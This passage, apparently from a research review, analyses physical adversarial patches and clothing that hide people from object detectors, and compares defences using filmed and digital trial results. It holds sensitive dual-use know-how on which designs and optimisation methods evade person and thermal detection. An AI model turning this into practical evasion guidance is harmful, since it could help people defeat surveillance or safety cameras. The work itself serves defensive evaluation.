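The simple test overestimated the attack's success rate in every case, by up to 50 percentage points on these detectors. It also failed to predict which kinds of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting made more difference than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

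Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this for the smallest patch, but the largest still succeeded on more than 80% of the signs with realistic pose and lighting. Realism reduced the success rate by 29 to 50 percentage points for the smallest patch but by only 13 to 18 for the largest, so it is less reassuring for larger patches. The team optimised each patch on only 50 images, so the attacks might also have been stronger with more data.

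They also attacked adversarially trained detectors, which had learned from attacked images made afresh during training. The smallest patch succeeded on 5.1% of signs against Faster R-CNN and 12.7% against YOLOF, while the largest succeeded on 53.6% and 64.3%. Against DINO, even the largest patch succeeded on only 4.3% of signs. Oddly, DINO detected signs with small patches more reliably than clean signs, perhaps because it had overfitted to the training patches. Stronger attacks, optimised on each sign separately, still succeeded only 2.7% of the time with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues tentatively concluded that the robustness was real, but called for further research because the result was so surprising.

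REAP is still a digital evaluation. It models pose and lighting well, but not the printer or everything a camera does to the image.

### Filmed trials in which defences held

For the physical part of their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues photographed printed copies of 30 selected patches with a phone. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 m), the light (five levels) and the angle. This gave 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is few for so many combinations. The attack weakened as the distance increased (AP rose from 60% to 85%) and as the light got brighter. The defences did worst when the wearer was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

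LGS and NAPGuard still removed the patches at different angles and distances. PAD had been one of the three best defences in the digital test, but many others outperformed it in the filmed test. It found the patches but also misidentified people as patches and covered them, so the detector still missed those people.

The patches in this trial targeted the detectors, and Zheng and colleagues did not adapt them to the defences. They tried adaptive attacks only in a separate digital test, where smoother patches got past LGS fairly easily. Attackers who print their patches already have a reason to make them smoother, so LGS may not work as well on film against an attacker who knows about it.

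*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a filmed test of its defence, DisPatch. The defence uses an image generator to redraw the whole picture in two passes, each covering alternate squares of a chessboard grid. It then keeps the redrawn pixels only where they differ most from the original, which is usually under the patch.

The physical test used a printed 12 × 12 inch (30 × 30 cm) patch, made with the person-hiding method of Thys and colleagues and attached to a person. It used 600 frames selected from several videos. The table shows the attack success rates.

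| Defence | YOLOv3, indoors | YOLOv3, outdoors in light | YOLOv3, outdoors in shadow | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors in light | Faster R-CNN, outdoors in shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | 100% | 42% | 43% | 36% |
| NutNet | 24% | 23% | 27% | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| PAD | 39% | 40% | 21% | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| DisPatch | 20% | 17% | 26% | 2% | 9% | 0% |

All three defences helped considerably. Ma and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the detector found the person with confidence above 0.9. With the more common threshold of 0.5, every attack success rate in the table would be the same or lower.

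Ma and colleagues optimised the printed patch against the detectors, not against DisPatch. They tested their adaptive attack only digitally. Patches that were harder for DisPatch to change were also weaker, and the AP of the undefended YOLOv3 rose from 49.8% to at least 76.1%. They also varied the patch size only digitally. When the side of the patch was 0.3 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box, AP stayed above 60% with DisPatch or NutNet and was below 10% without a defence.

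They also tested appearing attacks, using 873 photographs from APRICOT. Without a defence, patches meant to make the detector report any object succeeded in 42.4% of cases. DisPatch and NutNet reduced this rate to about 25%, and SAC reduced it only to 41.1%. The improvement from DisPatch and NutNet was smaller than in the filmed hiding test. No one had adapted these patches to the defences either.

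In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues tested a defence called APEX. Hiding attacks usually push a detector's confidence score for a person below 0.5, but seldom close to zero. APEX therefore searches for patches only inside boxes that score at least 0.1, looking for areas that share little information with their surroundings or have unusually abrupt edges. It outlines these areas with Segment Anything and repaints them.

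Wang and colleagues printed a 28 cm patch, also made with the method of Thys and colleagues, and filmed it at 1 m and 3 m. Across five detectors, the attack succeeded in 19% to 30% of cases without a defence and in 1% to 4% with APEX. Jedi did almost as well, while SAC made no difference. With PAD, the attack succeeded in 7% to 16% of cases. Wang and colleagues saw PAD covering parts of people's bodies, a fault that Zheng and colleagues also reported.

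APEX also worked under different lighting and with different clothing. In tests on YOLOv3 at 3 m, the attack success rate stayed between 1.9% and 4.0% from a dim hallway to full daylight, and was at most 7.0% with a black, striped or checked shirt. The filmed patch was again not adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues did design three adaptive attacks, which lowered AP only slightly, but they tested them digitally.

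The figures from these two trials are not directly comparable. Both used the same attack method, patches of similar size and YOLOv3, yet the attack's success rate without a defence was 80% to 100% in one and 23% to 30% in the other. The threshold of 0.9 probably explains part of the difference. The choice of patch may explain more, since Ma and colleagues optimised theirs on the detectors they tested, while Wang and colleagues appear to have used one patch for all five.

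Neither trial used a large patch. On a person 1.8 m tall in a box 0.6 m wide, the two patches cover 7% and 9% of the box, less than the 13% covered by the baseline patch in the digital size experiments.

### Is success in a digital test enough?

In their paper on ASD, Zhang, Chang and colleagues make the common argument that digital attacks are harder to defend against than physical ones, because printing, lighting and distance usually weaken an attack. If that is right, a defence that passes a digital test does not also need a filmed physical test.

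The argument includes the camera's effect on the attack but omits its effect on the defence. Let s be the share of images in which the attack beats the undefended detector, and r the share of those successes that the defence prevents. If the defence causes no new misses of its own, the attack beats the defended detector in a share s(1 − r) of the images. If s is 90% and r is 80% in a digital test, that share is 18%. If filming weakens the attack, reducing s to 60%, but also reduces r to 50%, the share rises to 30%, so the defended system does worse than in the digital test.

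The argument holds in general only if the defence works as well in front of a real camera as it does in digital tests. In a particular case, the argument could survive a small loss in performance. If s is 60%, for example, r could fall to 70% before the result became worse than the digital one. But nobody can know the size of the loss without testing the defence on camera.

Some loss is likely because distance blurs the fine detail that LGS and the entropy-based defences look for, and folds, shadows and patterned shirts can look like patches. *DIFFender* (2023) tested its defence on a classifier, using printed stickers on ten everyday objects and 256 frames in each setting. The results suggest that this loss occurs in practice. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

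| View | No defence | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 28.9% | 80.9% |
| Turned 15° sideways | 34.8% | 76.6% |
| Turned 30° sideways | 41.8% | 77.7% |
| Tilted 15° up or down | 36.7% | 75.4% |
| Varied distance | 35.9% | 73.8% |

DIFFender helped a great deal in every setting. But in all four settings other than head-on, the attack was weaker and the defended classifier was still less accurate. The differences in the last column are small enough that chance could explain some of them, though they all go the same way. (A later paper, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), reports that DIFFender also defeated worn patches at several angles, distances and postures.)

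PAD shows the same pattern more strongly. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, the attack on the undefended YOLOv3 succeeded more often outdoors in shadow (100%) than in light (80%), but with PAD it succeeded less often in shadow (21%) than in light (40%). In the trial by Wang and colleagues, moving from 1 m to 3 m reduced the attack's success rate on the undefended YOLOv3 from 29.7% to 23.4%, but raised it from 6.5% to 11.2% with PAD. PAD's results improved with distance on the other four detectors, so this is not a general rule. These comparisons are between filmed conditions, not between filmed and digital tests, but they show that a condition that weakens the attack can weaken the defence even more.

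Defences can also rank differently in digital and filmed tests. Jedi had the highest AP of nine defences against one set of digitally rendered clothes but came fifth on film. An earlier paper, *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), argued that researchers should test defences on real photographs of attacked objects, because how a camera records a sticker can affect whether the defence works.

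Physical attacks are not always weaker than digital ones. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested a clothing pattern called AdvTexture on an undefended Faster R-CNN. The detector's average precision (AP) was 0.21% with digitally rendered clothes and 0.23% with filmed real clothes. The images differed in other ways too, but the real clothes clearly lost little of their effect.

The argument is more convincing for certified defences. Their proofs allow any pixel values inside the patch region, so it doesn't matter how the printer or camera changes the pattern there. But the proofs assume that everything outside the region stays the same. A bright board can change the camera's automatic exposure, which alters the whole picture, and compression can spread the pattern a few pixels beyond its edge.

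Filmed and digital tests often differ in how much the attacker knows, as well as in whether a camera is used. With ASD on a normally trained Faster R-CNN, AP was 15.9% against digitally rendered AdvTexture clothes and 85.9% against real ones on film. The digital pattern was optimised against ASD, while the real clothes were made to fool the undefended detector, so the gap does not show that physical attacks are easier to stop. Separating the effect of the camera from that of the attacker's knowledge would require printing the adaptive pattern and filming it, which none of the patch trials by Zheng, Ma or Wang and their colleagues did.

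## One set of clothes tested against nine defences

In a trial published in October 2025, Zhang and colleagues printed an adaptive pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the outfit. They had optimised the pattern against two defences and an undefended detector together, and then tested the outfit against nine defences. Eight of these are heuristic defences described earlier: FNC, LGS, IDBD, SAC, APE, UDF, Jedi and NAPGuard. The ninth is adversarial training against faint noise spread over the whole image, not against patches or clothes.

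### Why clothes stand in for a very large patch

For a person 1.8 m tall, the patch that defeated FNC in the size experiment would be a board 57 cm across. Zhang and colleagues point out that people do not naturally walk around holding boards much larger than themselves, so tests with still larger boards would be of little use for judging real attacks. A printed shirt and trousers cover more of the body than the 57 cm board and look less odd.

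Clothes covered in an adversarial pattern also keep fooling the detector when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera. A patch on the front of a T-shirt worked while the wearer faced the camera, but stopped working as they turned because the camera saw only a bent slice of it. Their pattern, AdvTexture, repeats across the cloth. They optimised it by repeatedly cutting a piece from a random place in the pattern and improving that piece, so that any part the camera sees can attack the detector.

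The amount of cloth made a large difference in that study. Against YOLOv2, the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over nine confidence thresholds, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt.

A later comparison in *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of coverage more directly. It tested five existing patterns on a rendered person, each first as a local pattern and then repeated over the whole outfit. The table gives the ASR against an undefended YOLOv5.

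| Pattern | Local pattern | Repeated over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |

As a local pattern, AdvPatch did no better than clothes with a random camouflage print, which had an ASR of 12.8%. When repeated over the outfit, it succeeded in most images, although nobody had optimised it for that use.

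Still, clothes differ from an enlarged patch in more than size. They fold, wrap around the body and can be seen from every side. The attacker can also choose the colours of a whole outfit, whereas every patch in the size experiment on FNC had the same 300 × 300 pixels. If a defence stops a small patch but not clothes, the larger area is a likely reason, though it may not be the only one.

### From a rendered person to a tailored outfit

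Zhang and colleagues optimised the texture with software from *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). The software, mentioned earlier, renders a three-dimensional model of a dressed person in front of photographs of real scenes. The model's clothes are made of flat pieces, like a sewing pattern, so a tailor can later print the design and sew it together. At each step, the software runs the detector on a rendered image, takes the "person" box that best overlaps the figure, and adjusts the texture to lower that box's confidence.

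During optimisation, the software also bends the clothes' three-dimensional shape and slides the texture across the surface, to allow for the way real cloth hangs. The side edges of a shirt's front and back meet on the body but lie far apart on the sewing pattern, so sliding the texture on the pattern would put colours in the wrong places. Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore built a second flat map on which such edges touch. The software slides the texture on that map, then finds the point on the sewing pattern from which each pixel should take its colour.

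Hu, Chu and colleagues made two camouflage outfits to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN, one with these distortions and one without. On film, the first had an ASR of 85.94% and the second 19.27%. Clothes with a random camouflage print never hid their wearers. The team also printed 729 colours on cloth, photographed them and fitted a formula to predict how a screen colour would look on fabric.

Zhang and colleagues made two main changes. They no longer required the texture to look like camouflage, so every pixel could vary freely apart from a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbours. They also added the random shifts of the texture described earlier. In software, a texture optimised without these shifts lost more of its effect when it was slightly out of place.

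### Every defence fails against rendered clothes

Zhang and colleagues first tested the clothes in software against two object detectors, Faster R-CNN, which works in two steps, and FCOS, which works in one. They used 376 background photographs to optimise the clothes and another 130 to test them. For comparison, they also rendered clothes with a random texture. The table gives the average precision (AP) for finding the person.

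| Defence | Faster R-CNN, random texture | Faster R-CNN, adversarial texture | FCOS, random texture | FCOS, adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52% | 0.03% | 63.67% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training | 93.72% | 5.97% | 91.56% | 5.24% |
| FNC | 89.05% | 0.91% | 74.40% | 0.15% |
| LGS | 89.21% | 0.87% | 61.90% | 0.10% |
| IDBD | 88.31% | 1.72% | 64.11% | 0.05% |
| SAC | 48.46% | 0.43% | 29.60% | 0.04% |
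| APE | 88.31% | 0.05% | 63.01% | 0.03% |
| UDF | 73.25% | 1.51% | 76.15% | 6.74% |
| Jedi | 88.65% | 5.32% | 61.38% | 0.06% |
| NAPGuard | 87.35% | 0.08% | 62.46% | 0.02% |

Most of the defences failed even against a non-adaptive attack. On Faster R-CNN, a texture optimised on the undefended detector reduced AP to 5.32% or less with seven of the nine, so an attacker could have beaten those seven without knowing they existed. Only adversarial training and FNC kept AP above 7%. Zhang and colleagues then optimised a separate texture against each of them, and the table shows those results.

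The same defences had done far better against patches. In the earlier comparison of adversarially trained detectors, for example, Faster R-CNN with NAPGuard had an AP of 82.1% against an adaptive AdvPatch. In this test its AP was 0.08%, even though the clothes were not adapted to NAPGuard. The two tests differ in the detector's training as well as in the attack, so the gap cannot be attributed to size alone.

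Random textures did little harm on Faster R-CNN, where AP stayed between 87% and 94% with most defences. The main exception was SAC, which reduced AP to roughly half its undefended value on both detectors. SAC probably mistook the colourful cloth for a patch and erased part of the person, though Zhang and colleagues do not investigate the cause. UDF lowered AP on Faster R-CNN but raised it on FCOS.

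Even without a defence, FCOS had an AP of only 63.67% against random textures. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with ordinary clothes, so the low AP could come from the random texture or from something unnatural in the rendered figure. This matters little for the main result, because the adversarial texture reduced AP almost to zero on the same figure.

Each texture optimised on a single version of Faster R-CNN left at least one defence with an AP of 24% or more. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised one texture on three versions at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. In software, this texture reduced every defence's AP to 17.24% or less. It was a little weaker against adversarial training than the texture made for that defence alone (11.08% AP compared with 5.97%), because one pattern had to work on all three models.

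### Two actors and 128 frames

For the filmed test, Zhang and colleagues printed the joint texture on fabric and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two actors, 178 cm and 188 cm tall, wore the outfit and turned in a circle 4 m from the camera. The team sampled frames evenly from the video and drew the true boxes by hand. An attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the true box by more than half.

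The paper does not give the number of frames, but all its success rates at 4 m are multiples of 1/128. In the two earlier clothing studies by members of the same group, each actor appeared in one indoor and one outdoor video, and the researchers took 32 frames from each. Two actors would then give exactly 128 frames from four videos. The success rate without a defence, 96.09%, is 123 out of 128. (The paper's abstract gives it as 96.06%, which is apparently a slip.)

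The 128 frames are not independent, because with 32 frames in a full turn, neighbouring frames are only 11 degrees apart and show the same person in the same light. If they were independent, the usual 95% range would be about 56% to 73% for the lowest success rate in the trial, 64.84%, and about 91% to 98% for the undefended rate. If they contained only as much information as 32 independent frames, the range for the lowest rate would widen to roughly 48% to 79%. These ranges don't include differences between wearers, which can't be estimated from only two people.

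The table lists the joint outfit's results on Faster R-CNN in order of filmed success rate, alongside the AP for the same texture in software.

| Defence | Frames in which the attack succeeded (of 128) | ASR, filmed | AP, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83 | 64.84% | 11.08% |
| IDBD | 89 | 69.53% | 0.76% |
| UDF | 104 | 81.25% | 1.65% |
| LGS | 106 | 82.81% | 1.19% |
| Jedi | 112 | 87.50% | 17.24% |
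| APE | 121 | 94.53% | 0.36% |
| None | 123 | 96.09% | 0.19% |
| SAC | 123 | 96.09% | 0.60% |
| NAPGuard | 123 | 96.09% | 0.60% |
| FNC | 126 | 98.44% | 3.71% |

The detector missed the wearer in most frames whichever defence it had, and in that sense Zhang and colleagues are right to conclude that the outfit broke all nine. But some defences helped more than others. Adversarial training prevented 40 of the 123 misses, about a third, and IDBD prevented 34. UDF, LGS and Jedi each prevented between 11 and 19. The other four made almost no difference.

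Every defence ran on the same frames, so their results are easier to compare than the wide ranges suggest. The 40-frame gap between adversarial training and no defence is too large to be chance. The six frames between adversarial training and IDBD are too few to say which is better, and so are the three extra misses with FNC.

The attack succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as it did with no defence. The same was true of three other outfits in the trial, each optimised on a single model. The simplest explanation is that neither defence recognised the filmed cloth as a patch, so both passed the frames on unchanged. Both rely on networks trained to recognise patches, and a texture that covers a whole body contains no rectangular outline. If so, SAC behaved differently in software, where it reduced accuracy even against random textures.

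### Angle and distance

The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on to the camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a person's side is narrower and shows less of the pattern. Hu, Huang and colleagues had already found that their clothes were less effective from the side, even with no defence in use. From the front, the joint outfit had a success rate above 80% against every defence, including adversarial training. This figure comes from few frames, since even a 45-degree sector contains only about 16 of the 128.

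The averages over a full turn therefore understate the danger from someone walking straight towards a camera. They also make the trial look milder than most patch tests, which researchers usually film from the front because a patch needs to face the camera.

To study distance, Zhang and colleagues filmed people walking towards the camera and then away from it, so the footage showed only their fronts and backs. The outfit's success rate against the undefended detector averaged 99.22% and changed little over the walk. With LGS and UDF, the success rate dropped noticeably as the distance grew, especially beyond 6 m. Since the rate without a defence stayed nearly constant, these two defences must have helped more at long range.

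This is surprising for LGS because distance blurs the sharp edges it detects. It may be because a broad pattern shrinks with distance, so its colours change faster from one pixel to the next until blurring outweighs this effect. The two entropy-based defences, IDBD and Jedi, instead did better when the wearer was close.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the attack's success rate over the full turn at several distances. It fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi. They attribute the adversarial training result to the detector's known difficulty with small objects. Adversarial training was the most successful defence at 4 m, but it may be less useful for a camera that watches people from further away.

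Across all these distances, the paper reports only that the success rate stayed above 20% against every defence. The minimum at 4 m was much higher, at 64.84%. At some other distance, at least one defence probably stopped the outfit in well over half of the frames, though it would still have missed the wearer in at least a fifth of them.

### Why the digital and filmed rankings disagree

Jedi fell from first place in software to fifth on film, and other defences also changed rank. FNC fell from third to last, while IDBD rose from sixth to second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Jedi's good result in software depended on unrealistic rendering.

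This does not follow from the figures, because AP counts detections with a confidence below 0.5 and ASR does not. Jedi might have produced many of these low-confidence detections in both settings. The digital ranking below the top two is also almost meaningless, since the other seven defences all had an AP under 4%.

The film and software results use different measures, but they can be roughly compared. Each filmed frame shows one person, so if the detector draws no false boxes, its AP on film must be at least the share of frames in which it finds the person with a confidence above 0.5. With Jedi, it found the person in 16 of 128 frames, so its AP on film would be at least 12.5%, which is consistent with its 17.24% in software. By the same calculation, its AP with adversarial training would be at least 35% on film, compared with 11.08% in software, and with IDBD at least 30%, compared with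 0.76%.

Adversarial training, IDBD, UDF and LGS may therefore have overtaken Jedi on film because the printed clothes attacked them less effectively than the rendered ones did, not because Jedi became worse. False boxes could change this calculation, and the paper does not report them. Computing both AP and ASR on both sets of images would settle the question without new filming.

The adaptive joint texture seems to have lost some of its strength against adversarial training once it was printed and filmed. It lost no noticeable strength against FNC, where the detector found the wearer in only 2 of 128 frames. Zhang and colleagues had optimised the texture against both defences, so the attacker's knowledge was the same in the two cases.

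### How far the result reaches

The trial's filmed tests used only Faster R-CNN, with no YOLO detector or more recent design. The trial tested FCOS only in software. Clothes made for one detector often work poorly on another. In filmed tests by Hu, Huang and colleagues, clothes made to fool YOLOv2 had an average success rate of 74% against that detector and zero against Faster R-CNN. The joint outfit might therefore fail against other detectors, though an attacker could optimise a new outfit for them.

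Zhang and colleagues optimised the joint outfit against only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and FNC, so it was a transfer attack on the other seven. Outfits made specifically against one of those seven, such as IDBD or LGS, might succeed more often than this one. The filmed success rates for those seven defences are therefore closer to a minimum than to the highest rates an attacker could achieve.

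Two things could make the rates too high. First, the trial reports no filmed control in ordinary or randomly printed clothes, so a defence might have caused some of the misses, rather than the texture. The undefended detector's misses probably did come from the texture, since random textures never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN in the two earlier studies. For adversarial training, another outfit serves as a partial control. The adversarially trained detector missed the actors in only 5.47% of frames when they wore an outfit made to fool the undefended detector, so it can recognise people in garish clothes well enough.

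The overlap rule is the other possible source of inflation. Hu, Chu and colleagues warn that a detector may draw a box that clearly belongs to the person but is too large or too small to count as correct. They measured the success of two rendered patterns against Faster R-CNN as they lowered the required overlap.

| Overlap needed for a correct box | ASR of AdvTexture | ASR of AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
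| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

AdvTexture and the camouflage pattern AdvCaT look equally strong at the usual threshold of 0.5. But AdvTexture mostly made the detector misplace its boxes, so a system that only checks whether someone is there would still have reacted. AdvCaT removed the boxes altogether. Zhang and colleagues optimised their outfit with the same software as AdvCaT, which suggests that it also removes boxes, but they report success only at a threshold of 0.5.

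A frame-by-frame success rate also overstates how well a person evades a video camera. The adversarially trained detector found the wearer in 45 of the 128 frames, or about 11 times per turn if there were four turns, so an alarm that needs only one detection would have gone off. Someone who keeps facing the camera has a better chance of avoiding detection, because success rates were highest from the front.

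None of the nine defences is certified. Certificates that rely on covering or avoiding the patch do not apply when the pattern covers the whole body, but a certified defence might still find some of the wearers in practice. The trial also left out several heuristic defences that did well against patches, such as NutNet and PAD. It did not include *PBCAT* (2025) either, a form of adversarial training intended to work against adversarial textures as well as patches.

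### Later clothing attacks

Attackers have since made stronger clothes but have tested them mainly on undefended detectors. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (November 2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues described an outfit of shirt, trousers and hat. They optimised it over whole walking sequences with simulated cloth, giving more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, but did not test it against any defences.

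When filmed, their outfit hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames, or 61.7% without the hat. A frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box barely overlapped the person. The outfit tested against the nine defences had no hat, so an attacker could cover more of the body than Zhang and colleagues did.

Zhou, Chan and colleagues also counted how often the wearer stayed hidden for a whole clip of about three seconds. This happened in 39.6% of clips with the full outfit and 12.5% without the hat. Even without a defence, a detector that missed the wearer in most frames usually detected them at least once within a few seconds.

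The August 2026 attack by Wang, Long and colleagues builds a camouflage print from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. In software, its attack success rate against YOLOv5 was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT. On film, the rate was above 90% from most angles. The paper cites the trial of the nine defences but reports no test of its own clothes against any defence.

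Adding a thermal camera may not solve the problem either. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a black T-shirt with heating pads under a dye that turns transparent at about 30 °C. Within 50 seconds of being switched on, the shirt shows a coloured pattern to an ordinary camera and a warm shape to a thermal one. Its success rate in filmed tests was above 80%. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) covered a shirt and trousers with printed squares and squares of aluminium film, which look cold to a thermal camera. Against detectors that use both kinds of image, the clothes succeeded in an average of 71.0% of filmed cases, compared with 99.6% in software.

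## Whether the defences share one weakness

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their trial that the nine defences have a "common vulnerability". Their main evidence is that the joint outfit, which they optimised on the undefended detector, adversarial training and FNC, also beat the other seven defences.

The nine defences share a weakness in the limited sense that one outfit can beat them all, which the trial showed for Faster R-CNN. They may also all fail for the same reason, in which case a single repair might help all nine. The trial's other three outfits, each of which the team made for a single model, help to test whether the reason is the same.

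### Outfits made for one model

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of each outfit on film.

| Defence | Made for the undefended detector | Made for adversarial training | Made for FNC | Joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
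| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

Adversarial training and FNC have different weaknesses. The outfit made for the undefended detector hid the wearer in 95.31% of frames against FNC but in only 5.47% against adversarial training. The outfit made for FNC almost always worked against FNC but hid the wearer from the adversarially trained detector in only 7.81% of frames. FNC helped most against the outfit made for adversarial training, cutting misses from 87 to 60 of 128 frames.

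SAC and NAPGuard score exactly the same as the undefended detector in every column, probably because they left the frames unchanged. Their results therefore add little evidence that the defences share a weakness.

Jedi failed in a different way. For two of the outfits, the detector missed the wearer in more frames with Jedi than without it (107 against 87, and 124 against 100). Jedi must have altered those frames, perhaps erasing too much of the wearer for the detector to recognise a person.

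The defences differ less when tested in software. The next table gives the average precision (AP) against the rendered versions of the three single-model textures.

| Defence | Made for the undefended detector | Made for adversarial training | Made for FNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 4.40% | 1.94% |
| Adversarial training | 62.65% | 5.97% | 69.12% |
| FNC | 7.59% | 22.30% | 0.91% |
| LGS | 0.87% | 7.09% | 4.41% |
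| IDBD | 1.72% | 5.05% | 4.20% |
| SAC | 0.43% | 4.67% | 2.23% |
| APE | 0.05% | 4.99% | 2.03% |
| UDF | 1.51% | 8.01% | 6.31% |
| Jedi | 5.32% | 24.18% | 8.04% |
| NAPGuard | 0.02% | 5.72% | 2.26% |

Only adversarial training differs much from the other defences. The texture made for the undefended detector left the other eight with an AP below 8%, including LGS and IDBD, which stopped the printed version in about three quarters of the frames. Much of their success on film probably came from the texture losing detail when it was printed and filmed. It is therefore weaker evidence of a separate weakness than the results for adversarial training, which hold whether or not the texture is printed.

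Three things could explain these results. The defences may share an assumption that adversarial patterns are small and stand out. They may fail together because they all protect the same detector. Or they may have separate weaknesses that one large pattern can exploit at once.

### The assumption that patterns are small and stand out

If this assumption is the shared weakness, a pattern that violates it should defeat every defence that relies on it, even when the attacker knows nothing about those defences. The other defences should still work.

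Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested patches that do not stand out. For each photograph, their method picks a place that is important for classification and where people are unlikely to notice a change. It then changes the brightness of the original pixels while keeping their basic colour. The patches cover 14% of the image's area, but 28 participants with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of cases.

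They made these patches to force an undefended ResNet-50 to output the label "toaster", then passed the images through six defences. Two are new to this report: Jujutsu looks for areas with an unusually strong influence on the classifier, and DiffPAD repairs the image with a diffusion model. The table compares the patches' attack success rates with those of Brown and colleagues' conspicuous sticker.

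| Patch | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | Digital Watermarking | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous sticker | 46.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| Inconspicuous patch | 78.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

This is good evidence that all six defences depend on patches being conspicuous, since the attack was not tailored to any of them. The attack is less of a threat on the street, because it fits each patch to one photograph whose pixels the attacker already has, and a person walking past a camera cannot get the image's pixels in advance.

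Adversarial clothes probably get past SAC and NAPGuard because they look unlike the patches in those defences' training data. The clothes are conspicuous, so they can't be succeeding by blending in. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which includes patches that resemble pictures of dogs, supports this explanation. SAC's masks overlapped these patches by at most 1.3%, compared with 21% for the patch of Thys and colleagues, so SAC did almost nothing against them either.

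Zheng and colleagues attribute the dog patches' success to how much they differ from the patches the defences have learned, rather than to a lack of fine detail. They measured this difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which calculates how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an image-recognition network. Among patches made against Faster R-CNN, the garish kinds were 57 to 75 apart from one another but 149 to 173 from the dog patches. The dog patches were also further from clean images than the garish ones were, so a resemblance to ordinary image content is not what sets them apart.

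One garish pattern was an exception that fits this account well. The method behind the AdvTexture clothes produced a patch for YOLOv2 whose distance from every other kind of patch was at least 142. With NAPGuard, AP was 47.5% against this patch and 68.4% against the patch of Thys and colleagues.

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied patches should help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, AP rose by an average of 15.09 points over seven attacks. SAC's very large gain against AdvCloak accounts for much of that average, and the median gain was 8 points. Against the dog patches, the gains ranged from 5.6 to 14.3 points. After retraining, NAPGuard reached an AP of 85% to 86% against the five attacks represented in its new training data, which included both dog and garish patches, but 71% to 73% against the two that were not. Retraining therefore removed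 most of the disadvantage for known kinds of patch and part of it for new ones.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a similar dependence on familiar images. NAPGuard's AP for finding patches was 99.5% on the INRIA pedestrian photographs but 43% to 58% on high-resolution datasets. PAD also missed many patches in the high-resolution datasets, although it needs no training on patches. The small objects in those images may be part of the reason.

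Unfamiliarity cannot explain every failure. All nine heuristic defences in the benchmark did 18 to 49 points worse against AdvCloak than against a standard square patch, including LGS and PAD, which do not learn from example patches. The assumption that patterns are small and stand out also does not explain why the joint outfit beat adversarial training, which does not search for patches.

When two defences do share an assumption, an attack on one should also help against the other. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such defences, LGS and ILP (Inpainting with Laplacian Prior), which both look for abrupt changes between pixels. The tests used optical flow, the task of estimating how each part of a scene moves between two video frames. The table shows how far, in pixels, a patch shifted the motion estimated by FlowNetC, an older network.

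| Patch | With LGS | With ILP |
|---|---|---|
| Made without knowledge of either defence | 3.75 | 4.66 |
| Made for LGS | 23.36 | 23.04 |
| Made for ILP | 10.99 | 55.26 |

Each adaptive patch did much more damage against both defences than the ordinary patch. On the other six networks, the defences themselves distorted the estimates, so those results are weak evidence about transfer. In the clothing trial, by contrast, the outfits made to attack adversarial training and FNC each worked less well against the other defence than against the undefended detector.

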